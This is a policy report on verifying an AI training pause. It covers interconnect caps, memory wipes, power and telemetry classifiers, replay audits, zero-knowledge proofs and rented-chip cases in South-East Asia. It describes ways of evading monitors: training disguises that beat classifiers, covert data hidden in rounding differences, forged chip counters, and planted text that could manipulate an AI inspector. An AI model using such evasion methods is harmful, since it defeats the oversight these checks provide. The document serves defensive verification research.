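A public assessment of Plan A's verification methods in July 2026 roughly estimated how much a cap of 10 MB/s per rack would still slow low-communication training. It applied the communication pattern of one such training run, for the 72-billion-weight model Covenant-72B, to a model with a trillion weights. For every five minutes of computing, a rack would need about 50 minutes to send its update. Training would therefore be about ten times slower, whereas the simple calculation had suggested it would nearly stop.

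This is weak evidence about frontier training. Covenant-72B used about 20 copies of the model, whereas a frontier data centre divided into separate racks would need thousands. If thousands of copies that rarely communicate learn less efficiently than 20 do, the true slowdown would be more than tenfold. No one trained the same model conventionally for comparison, so it is also unclear how much the method reduced the model's quality. In a controlled comparison using 16 copies of a model with 2 billion weights, the low-communication version performed as well as the conventional one, but that model was even further from frontier size.

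The estimate could also be too high, because it assumes the methods of one existing run, and a developer facing a long pause would have good reason to improve them. According to the source of the ranking, there is no apparent fundamental reason why training has to involve more communication than inference, and any of these measures might fail if AI systems could design new training methods quickly. For now, the tenfold figure is best treated as a warning that the slowdown could be modest. The twentyfold figure from the Azure traffic is of the same order, but it comes from an even smaller test.

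How strong the limit needs to be depends on how many chips are hidden. The AI Futures Project optimistically estimates that as little as 0.1% of the world's compute might escape monitoring. If nearly all the rest stayed on, as in Plan A, a tenfold slowdown would still leave the declared chips with about a hundred times the training capacity of the hidden ones. A thousandfold slowdown would make the two about equal. Slowing the declared chips further would help little, because a violator could do as well with the hidden ones.

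### Memory wipes

Low-communication training requires each rack to build up changes to the model. Regular memory wipes would destroy those changes unless the rack had sent them through the capped network first. After each wipe, the operator would reload only an approved model.

The verifier has to confirm the wipe without trusting the operator's hardware. In Amodo Design's approach, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*, the verifier sends a short random key, and the machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations, with a time limit too short for the machine to recalculate them. Correct answers within that limit show that the numbers filled the memory and displaced whatever was there before. Every connected device has to do this at the same time, since data could otherwise move from one to another.

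Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and erased more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory as well as an attached drive. It then measured how fast a server with H200 chips could calculate the numbers. Scaling those speeds up to a compute tray with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips gives an estimate of about 43 minutes for a wipe, excluding disks.

Including disks raises the estimate to about 24 hours. This figure is extrapolated from a test on a single 1 TB drive rather than from wiping a GB200 system. Amodo filled the drive in an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of about 160 MB/s compared with an advertised 4,000 MB/s. A GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take 15 times as long if its drives were equally slow and were filled one after another. Faster drives, or filling several at once, could reduce the time considerably.

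It is less clear how much memory would survive the wipe. According to the July 2026 assessment, Amodo's figures imply that over 100 TB would stay unwiped across a whole rack, enough for about a hundred copies of a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. This appears to be spare capacity inside the disks that ordinary software cannot reach. Amodo expects future work to get the unwipeable memory below 1 GiB by running the wipe from a minimal operating system, but that figure seems to leave out the disks' spare capacity. Even this target would only just meet the ranking's 99.99% standard, which is based on the risk that a rack with about 19 TB of chip memory could hold a hidden 1 GB model, or 0.005% of the total.

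Plan A's side replied that the disks could be kept outside the inference racks. After each wipe, the racks would reload approved models over a fast connection from a separate store. The racks would then have no slow disks to fill and no spare disk space for hiding data, and the wipe might take the 43 minutes that Amodo estimated for everything else. Amodo also lists separate storage among the designs it wants to investigate. Moving the storage would require rebuilding the racks, and nobody appears to have tested it at that scale.

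A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of a rack's working time. Between wipes, a rack limited to 10 MB/s could send at most about 860 GB, less than one uncompressed update for a trillion-weight model. But compressed updates, or updates for smaller models, could get through in a few hours, so the ranking calls for wipes every few minutes, which is impossible while each wipe takes 43 minutes.

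### Detecting training from power draw and telemetry

Interconnect limits and wipes are meant to make diversion inefficient. Verifiers could also try to recognise training as it happens. During training, a chip runs the model forwards, as in inference, then backwards to calculate the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Training also has a distinctive repeating pattern, because the chips update the weights at the end of each step.

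Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that classifying computing work by its power consumption would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still found little evidence on how difficult it would be. Earlier classifiers had recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but no one had systematically tested classifiers against operators who disguised their work. No published study had given false-positive rates for detection by power draw. Ansari adds that power alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

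Two studies have since supplied some of the missing numbers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, then built a classifier to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. It was more than 99% accurate on a type of chip not included in its training data.

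Rahman and Tajdari tested concealment over five rounds of disguising training and then improving the classifier. They developed 20 families of disguise and tested each on a classifier trained only on the others. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Detection rates for those disguises, the hardest cases, ranged from 43% to 87%. Disguised training that ran on several chips at once was much easier to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging for verifiers because a frontier run needs thousands of chips, but the test machines had at most eight.

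If a tenth of the end-2025 chip stock, or 2 million chips, stayed in permitted use, a false-positive rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 61,000 chips at any moment. That is not far short of the 80,000 needed for a run the size of Grok 4's in 180 days. Repeated readings would remove random errors, but they would not help if certain kinds of honest work consistently resembled training. Inspectors would have to learn in advance which kinds those are. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues more generally that a technical mismatch does not reveal its cause, and that an agreement would soon collapse if verifiers treated every malfunction as a violation.

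All of Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer who does not control the machine, but it is a poor assumption when the operator is the suspect. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say that their method would need tamper-resistant readings, an authenticated connection to the verifier and protected monitoring software.

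Monfared and colleagues looked for signals that do not depend on the counters. In one test, a verifier sends calculations of known difficulty to the chip and times the answers, which arrive more slowly if the chip is busy with other work. A related test shows whether particular data is in the chip's own memory. These tests can indicate that a chip is busy, but not what it is doing, and some of them use considerable power. Monfared and colleagues offer them as rough indicators rather than proof.

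Another solution is for the verifier to own the sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and measured the GPU's current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using these recordings, a classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The operator cannot forge this signal in software and would have to change the computation.

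Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded training under four disguises and tested a detector on each one after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth, which changes only a small fraction of the model's weights, 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when the weights change raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so concealment alone would require about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips.

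These are the best published results against an operator who tries to hide training, but they come from tests of one chip and four disguises. The models had 4 to 21 billion weights, and every training recording included at least one complete update of the weights. A five-second recording of a frontier run with 10-second steps might not include a complete update, so inspectors would need longer recordings. They would also need access to the machines and some way to protect a very large number of probes. In an informal demonstration in 2026, a small training job followed a chosen power curve, which suggests that determined operators could disguise training in more ways than the four tested.

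### Clusters that are allowed to train

All these tools depend on a pause that permits inference and forbids training. But some permitted residual compute may be for science, and scientists also train models, for instance to predict protein structures or the weather. The MIRI draft would also allow approved training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. On a cluster used for permitted training, an interconnect limit strict enough to stop forbidden training would stop the permitted training too, and frequent memory wipes would erase its progress.

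Power and telemetry classifiers would detect that the cluster was training, which its operator had already declared. The published tests do not show that these classifiers can tell a protein model from a language model. A limit on the cluster's size would help little unless it was very strict. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 180 days, six times the threshold for the MIRI draft's prohibition. To know what such a cluster is training, inspectors have to examine the work itself, for example by recomputing a sample of it.

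## Auditing a sample of the work done on declared clusters

Inspectors can record the data that enters and leaves a declared cluster, choose some of the recorded jobs at random, and rerun them to check whether the results match the operator's account. Verification researchers call this replay. Replay happens after the fact and does nothing to slow training, but it can establish which model a cluster was running.

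Two related papers describe how such an audit might work between rival states. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, specifies the recording equipment. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft for MIRI, sets out the whole audit.

### The steps of an audit

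1. Inspectors seal off the cluster so that data can pass only through known cables, and fit each cable with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic.
2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Any change to the data would produce a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. The verifier receives only the hashes.
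3. The operator stores the full traffic and writes a manifest that lists which job produced which hashes.
4. The verifier picks hashes at random. The operator has already committed to its record by then, so it cannot tidy up the selected jobs.
5. The operator passes the data behind those hashes to a sealed auditing facility inside the data centre. Computers there check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared model on the declared input, and compare the result with the recorded output.
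6. The facility releases a short verdict and nothing else.

An operator fails the audit outright if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match the hash. A recomputed output that differs from the recorded one could also result from a technical fault, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate.

Cankaya and colleagues' design does not require either side to trust the other's electronics. A passive glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the site. Another component rewrites the parts of each network packet that the operator could otherwise choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. This removes most of the room for hidden messages in the traffic.

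Storing the record would cost little by data-centre standards. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and allow a generous 200 bytes per token. A year of traffic would then take up about 1.26 billion gigabytes. The hard drives to hold it would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. In a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world would be under 0.01% of the data centre's cost.

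### The chance of catching a training run

Suppose the verifier checks each computation with probability q, and n of the computations are false. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1%, the verifier has a 63% chance of catching a violator who submits 1,000 false computations and a 95% chance with 3,000. A single forbidden query would almost certainly go undetected. A training run is much easier to catch because it needs thousands of successive steps, usually with many chips working on each, and the violator avoids detection only if none of that work is sampled.

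Cankaya uses the same formula, but with q as the false share of the work and n as the number of checks. Three thousand checks without a failure give 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the work was false, whatever the size of the cluster.

The table applies this version to the earlier example of a pause that leaves 2 million H100e in permitted use. Each forbidden run lasts 180 days and is not slowed by an interconnect limit.

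| Forbidden run | Chips diverted | Share of permitted compute | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 80,000 | 4% | About 75 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 0.8% | About 370 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 0.08% | About 3,700 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 0.008% | About 37,000 |

Even the last row requires only about 200 checks a day across 2 million chips, so replay could cover the small runs that an interconnect limit might let through. If such a limit slows a run tenfold, about a tenth as many checks are needed.

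These numbers depend on three assumptions, the first being that the record is complete. The table treats each check as covering an equal slice of chip time, but taps at the edge of a data centre record only the data going in and out. Chips could spend part of their time on genuine inference and the rest on something else, and every recorded output would still pass. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their taps do not directly prevent hidden work. The taps are meant to stop the operator from getting the results out.

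Verifiers would therefore also have to check that the declared jobs account for the cluster's capacity. Replay helps because it shows how much computing each job really needed. Power measurements could help too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the hidden computing consistent with a power reading. The weakest limit requires only a meter and the declared number format. Further checks and assumptions, including knowledge of the data that the declared jobs actually processed, lower it about twentyfold.

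Little real data is available to test such accounting. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an H200, including some of training hidden in declared inference. For whole data centres, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) had to use synthetic power data.

Each item in the record must also represent a limited amount of work. If an operator could declare a month of computing as one job, a whole training run might have only a handful of items, and rechecking any of them would occupy a cluster for weeks. If no item could exceed ten seconds on one H100, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have about 250 million items, and checking one item in 80 million would give a 95% chance of detection.

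Finally, honest work has to give the same result when the auditor repeats it. AI chips round their calculations, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the next word a model produces. If the auditor tolerates small differences, the operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even the best tolerant method leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

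An auditor who tolerates no differences will get false alarms instead. If honest work failed one check in 10,000, the 37,000 checks in the last row would produce about four false alarms, more than the three genuine failures expected from the forbidden run. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the operator log everything that affects rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last item changes from moment to moment during inference. They also point to DeepSeek, which has published software that makes its models' outputs repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

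### Three ways to recompute the sample

Somebody has to run the selected jobs again, and the choice of hardware determines what the verifier learns and what the operator risks.

| Method | What it reveals | Main cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on hardware the verifier trusts | The program, model and data, at least to the machine | Spare chips and strict isolation | Whether an unfamiliar program is a form of training |
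| Replay on hardware only the operator trusts | Hashes and the sizes of inputs and outputs | Spare chips | What the program does |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the statement being proved | Far more computing per check | Whether the chips originally did the work that way |

Replay on hardware the verifier trusts gives the strongest evidence about the program. Classifying arbitrary code as training or inference could be difficult, especially if the operator has obscured it. Plan A avoids this problem by allowing only inference code and model weights from an approved list, so the auditor only has to check that the program is on the list. The July 2026 assessment of Plan A's verification methods suggests that a replay server might have 1% of the data centre's capacity and run at a tenth of the efficiency because it has to imitate the operator's chips. It could then check 0.1% of the work, the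 value of q used above.

The operator worries that the verifier's machine will leak secrets. According to the same assessment, physical isolation might limit any leak to around a kilobit a second, so a one-terabyte model would take 250 years to leak out. But a valuable training method or a sensitive conversation with a customer might fit on a page, so isolation that protects the model's weights may not protect these.

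If only the operator trusts the hardware, the secrets are safe but the verifier cannot inspect the program. Cankaya proposes a compromise with at least three separate systems, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and no verdict leaves the facility unless they agree. Fast commercial chips can still do the heavy computing. A small trusted computer sends them the inputs but withholds the claimed output, so a compromised chip could not simply return the expected answer.

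A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An operator could use one to prove that a particular model, identified only by its hash, produced a particular output. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself would take about half a second at 40% utilisation.

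Sampling reduces this overhead because the operator has to prove only the jobs the verifier selects. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could generate about 11,000 such proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the declared jobs were false. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance, if zkLLM's measured scaling holds that far beyond the models tested. The overhead also varies widely between systems. In the July assessment's own experiments with tiny models, a proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation.

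*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to models with up to 70 billion weights. It acknowledges that the proof covers a standardised integer version of the model, so a valid proof is not evidence that the original floating-point computation took place. Ordinary replay has a similar limitation, so all three methods need to be combined with accounting for chip time. Some past proof systems have also had faulty rules that let false statements pass, and if that happened, an auditor would have no failed check to investigate.

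### Bounding the data and computing behind each output

Verifiers would not need to inspect a program if they could show that it did too little work at a time to be training. Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a way to show this in *Verifiable Constraints on Frontier Training via Proofs of Compartmentalization*. They call a workload compartmentalised if it splits into separate items, each with limited input data, output data and computation. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it.

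One of the authors has given rough figures for the gap. Anyone with a fixed copy of a model and its code can reproduce an inference output from a small input, since even a million tokens of text take up only about 2 MB. Reproducing the final model from a training run on a trillion tokens would take a million times as much data and computing, so the run would break both limits.

Dividing the run into steps that each process no more text than an ordinary request would not bring it under the input limit, because each step also needs the model as the previous step left it and the running totals that the training method keeps. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, this state takes up 10–20 TB. The auditor would have to count it as input because it is not part of the fixed copy, and it is five to ten million times the limit. Even if compressed 146-fold, as Covenant-72B's updates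 were, a 10 TB state would be more than 30,000 times the limit.

Reuter and colleagues claim that a data centre could not pass their checks during a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to pass them. So far the claim rests on argument, and their abstract mentions no experiment. The July assessment found the proposal promising but did not establish whether it works. In a convincing test, a skilled team would know the limits and try to train a useful model within them.

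The approach also requires verifiers to control how often operators can replace the approved files, because each new set of weights brings in terabytes of data that do not count towards any item's limit. The limits would not prevent operators from running the inference part of reinforcement learning, since each attempt at a task would look like an ordinary request.

### Which parts exist

Engineers have built several components of such an audit, mostly for other purposes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo Design, have prototyped network taps for AI verification. Alternatively, chip makers could in principle have the hardware sign a certificate for each output, naming the input and the model that produced it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that academics have worked on such certificates but no vendor offers them. The certificates would also require the verifier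 to trust the chip, which the Oxford design was meant to avoid.

| Part of the audit | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording traffic | Two prototypes for AI verification; commercial taps in stock exchanges | A tap that has survived attacks by expert testers |
| Removing hidden messages | A reprogrammed network switch that handles 100 gigabits a second | A simpler device whose workings both sides can check |
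| Exact replay | Cankaya's software emulator, shown on a model with 4 billion weights | Efficient replay of frontier models |
| Sealed auditing facility | Nuclear arms-control devices that analyse warheads and show only a yes or no | A version that can rerun AI work |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs of inference for models of up to 70 billion weights | Proofs of frontier training |
| Bounded workloads | A theoretical argument | Any published test |

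The Oxford recording device is a design, supported by a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second, far below the speed of a data centre's connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. It could need only one inference server, one recording device and one verification server.

Their design also assumes that no data can bypass the taps, for instance through radio signals or power lines. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is somewhat encouraging, since it concludes that proven technologies would already allow purpose-built inference sites with strict partitions and one-way links. But those sites are meant to keep outsiders from stealing a model. During a pause, the operator itself might try to get data out, and it would know the building better than any inspector.

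### Science clusters

On a cluster that is allowed to train scientific models, a successful replay shows that the operator trained the model it declared, but the auditor still has to decide whether the pause permits that model. Limits on data and computing per item don't help with this decision, because permitted training would exceed them too.

A rule in Cankaya's draft would make such an audit possible by requiring developers to commit by hash to every saved version of a model and to the training data used between versions. An auditor could then choose a random stretch of training, start from the saved version before it, rerun the steps on the recorded data, and compare the result with the operator's record. The taps would have to enclose the entire training cluster or capture some of the much heavier traffic inside it. Cankaya expects that internal taps could probably record only random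 samples of that traffic.

The audit would need few checks. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 16% of the computing that 1,000 H100s can do in 180 days, so 17 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding it. If each check repeated one ten-second training step, a replay server with ten H100s could in principle complete all 17 in about five hours. If the replay ran ten times slower, it would take about two days.

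Setting a rule for what counts as science is much harder. Training data is probably the best clue, since protein sequences and weather readings look nothing like the general text and code used for chatbots. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the origin of training data among what inspectors could verify now or soon. But a model meant to help chemists might learn from research papers and computer code, and a record of where these came from would not settle whether the model was a scientific tool or a general language model. The agreement would need to specify which data, model sizes and model types are permitted. Cankaya would also require every model to pass a standard set of tests before anyone used it, and these could check for broad abilities that the declared purpose does not explain.

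Human inspectors could not read millions of records, and the operator would not want them to. Cankaya suggests AI models inside the sealed facility could read the sampled records and return short verdicts. In one demonstration, an AI inspector used power, memory and temperature readings to distinguish training from inference and estimate a model's size. Telling a permitted scientific model from a forbidden one is a different task, and text planted in the records could manipulate the inspecting model. Humans would probably have to settle doubtful cases on appeal.

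Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually reduce the need to show anyone the training data. *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) starts from the premise that no technical means of verifying training exists yet. It proposes a design that would let a developer prove how much computing a run used, what kind of training it was and which filters the data had passed, with a target overhead of under 10%. Earlier systems could prove only inference or light fine-tuning. Until someone demonstrates the new design at scale, replay is the more realistic option for science clusters.

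Some scientific projects may train at several sites or move a finished model to another data centre. One commenter on Cankaya's overview suggested monitoring every site and requiring the hashes of data leaving one site to match those of data entering another. Inspectors could then confirm that the model had not gone to an undeclared cluster on the way.

### Permitted outputs as training data for undeclared chips

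An audit can confirm that an approved model produced every output of a declared cluster, but it doesn't show how those outputs are used afterwards. They could serve as training data for a small undeclared cluster, so misusing permitted compute and hiding chips can reinforce each other, as noted earlier for reinforcement learning. If, for illustration, generating attempts at tasks took 90% of the computing in a run of Grok 4's size and the declared cluster did that part, the hidden site would need 8,000 H100s for 180 days instead of 80,000. A hidden pool of 0.1% of the world's chips, too small for the full run in that time, would then be more than large enough.

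Some audit rules would make the combination less useful, most importantly the rule that declared clusters may run only models from an approved list, with fixed weights. In reinforcement learning, the model that produces the attempts normally improves as training proceeds. Under this rule, declared clusters could not run successive versions of a covert model, so the hidden site would have to rely on the outputs of an approved model that never changed.

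To enforce the rule, verifiers also have to watch what enters a cluster. The Oxford design records incoming data but does not limit hidden messages in it, since users' prompts and files can contain almost anything. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to future work. Memory wipes would help, because they remove any unapproved model that has got through.

A declared cluster can produce less without a record if its operator has to account for its chip time. The 95% standard in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* would leave less than 5% of capacity for secretly generating attempts. The paper's stricter standard for recomputation is meant to stop an operator from hiding these attempts inside ordinary outputs.

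None of these rules covers outputs that an approved model openly produces for a customer. Auditors could screen the sampled records for bulk requests that look like orders for training data, and could search them again later with better software, since operators keep the records. But many lawful businesses also order text, code or solved problems in bulk, so these searches would mostly produce leads to follow up. The rules could also require operators to record who receives large volumes of output, but those records would be only as reliable as the operators' knowledge of their customers.

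## The record of rented compute with a concealed user

The owner of a cluster often doesn't decide what runs on it. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. A front company could rent declared chips in the same way. No pause is in force, so the closest evidence on concealed users comes from US export controls. These largely stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips but for years allowed them to rent the same chips abroad.

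Such rentals were generally lawful. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US rules generally permitted Chinese customers to use chips outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and screening against sanctions lists. The US Commerce Department did not tighten the rules until November 2026. The cases below are therefore evidence of how hard it is to establish who uses rented chips, not of how often tenants cheat.

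### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

A provider needs some information to run its business, such as who signed the contract, who pays, and how many chips the customer rents and for how long. It can also measure power draw and network traffic.

| Provider's record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and identity documents | Which company signed | Whether that company acts for someone else |
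| Payments | The amount and the paying account | Where the money came from |
| Chip count and rental period | The largest training run the customer could have completed | Whether the customer trained anything |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and addresses | The content, if the customer encrypts it |
| Power draw and chip readings | How busy the chips are, and often whether they are training | Which model they are training, and for whom |

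The easiest thing to establish about a tenancy is how much compute the customer rents. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 in two ways, from its disclosed electrical capacity and from its reported cloud spending, and the results differed by only about 6%. A provider can be more exact because it has the contract. Outsiders have more trouble when customers pay different prices for different chips. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's.

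Providers usually do not see the code their customers run. Customers who rent whole servers often control the operating system and encrypt their data. Resellers also hide the final user. They rent chips in bulk and sublet them, so the owner, whose contract is with the reseller, may never learn who the reseller's customers are.

Providers rarely share what they do know. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can remotely use about 1.03 million H100e abroad, more than they have from any other single source. This is also its least certain estimate, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies based in China, and none would say.

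Distance slows the connection between the user and the data centre, but not the connections among the chips inside it. This casts doubt on ChinaTalk's view that delays over long distances would probably prevent large-scale training on these chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a US senator's letter that cites reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance trained AI models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

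### Three cases from South-East Asia

The smallest case involved about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from autumn 2025, which found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to 32 GB200 systems in a deal worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, so it knew who its tenant was, while the public found out from journalists. The chips amount to about 5,800 H100e, enough for a run of roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days at the utilisation assumed earlier.

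A much larger case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had become the biggest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). Reuters later reviewed 110 of the company's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest transactions involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. They include a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems. The two may overlap, since both amended an existing agreement.

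Both entries work out at about $3.5 million per system, close to the $3.1 million per 72-chip rack implied by INF Tech's deal. If Apex's 440 systems were similar racks, they held about 32,000 chips, or 79,000 H100e, which is almost exactly what a 180-day run of Grok 4's size would need. But Reuters could not tell from the records who used this computing power, or whether Chinese companies had used it remotely. The records also did not show any hardware reaching China.

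Apex's ownership and a financial link to Megaspeed were both on record. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) cites an agreement of 18 June 2024 in which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex as security. Culper Research drew attention to the link 23 months later, in May 2026, when it alleged that Alibaba might be financing Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. Culper, a short-seller, stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell. In November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's major customers.

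Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent capacity, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The source said such prepayments are common between data-centre companies and their customers, so the payments alone would not have exposed anything improper. Nvidia may have known about the arrangement early. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Introduced Alibaba to Alleged Chinese Spy Alice Huang* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia sales staff suggested renting through Megaspeed after the US restricted chip sales in 2022. The report does not establish that Alibaba knowingly broke export laws or that Nvidia deliberately helped with illegal shipments.

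US officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) takes its timeline from a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers a month later. The statement announced no charges. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba calls Apex's listing an error. The investigation is mainly about whether chips, including some that are allegedly missing, were smuggled to China, which is a separate question from who rented the rest.

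In the third case, the alleged deception took place when the servers were bought. Singapore police announced in July 2026 that three companies in the Aperia group, a cloud business, would face fraud charges. According to *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026), the charges allege that Aperia officers falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Epoch AI had earlier listed about 10,000 H100s in smuggling allegations against Aperia. If the charges are true, the cloud provider was itself the front company. The alleged false statements ran from November 2023 to February 2025, ending about 16 months before the announcement.

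A forbidden 180-day run would have finished long before either Apex's role or Aperia's alleged statements were exposed, and the tenant could have returned the chips by then. Inspectors in a pause might be much faster, since they would have access rights that journalists and foreign investigators lack. But they would need to identify a tenant's backers when the rental begins, because untangling contracts and company records afterwards takes a long time.

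### Customer-identity checks and US law

"Know your customer" rules require a provider to establish who a customer is, who owns it and sometimes what it will use the chips for. The Biden administration proposed such a rule for cloud companies in January 2024, and ChinaTalk argues that the government needs it, or something similar, to enforce its existing controls. A narrower version, in the Federal Register (2026), applies to chips sold to China under licence and requires the recipient to screen its remote users and keep out unauthorised ones.

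The Commerce Department did not traditionally treat cloud computing as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369–22, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill has not become law, but in November the department issued its own rule.

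Under the US rule described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also applies to data-centre operators that had no part in importing the chips, and it can cover a permitted customer that trains models for a restricted one.

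Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the restricted countries. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a violation. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence.

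Identity checks cannot enforce every part of the rule. The rule exempts data centres that provide computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. A supplier may know who the customer is and still not know whether the customer is using the chips to recommend products or to train a language model. A pause that permits some uses and forbids others would face this problem with every tenant, so it would need workload audits as well as identity checks.

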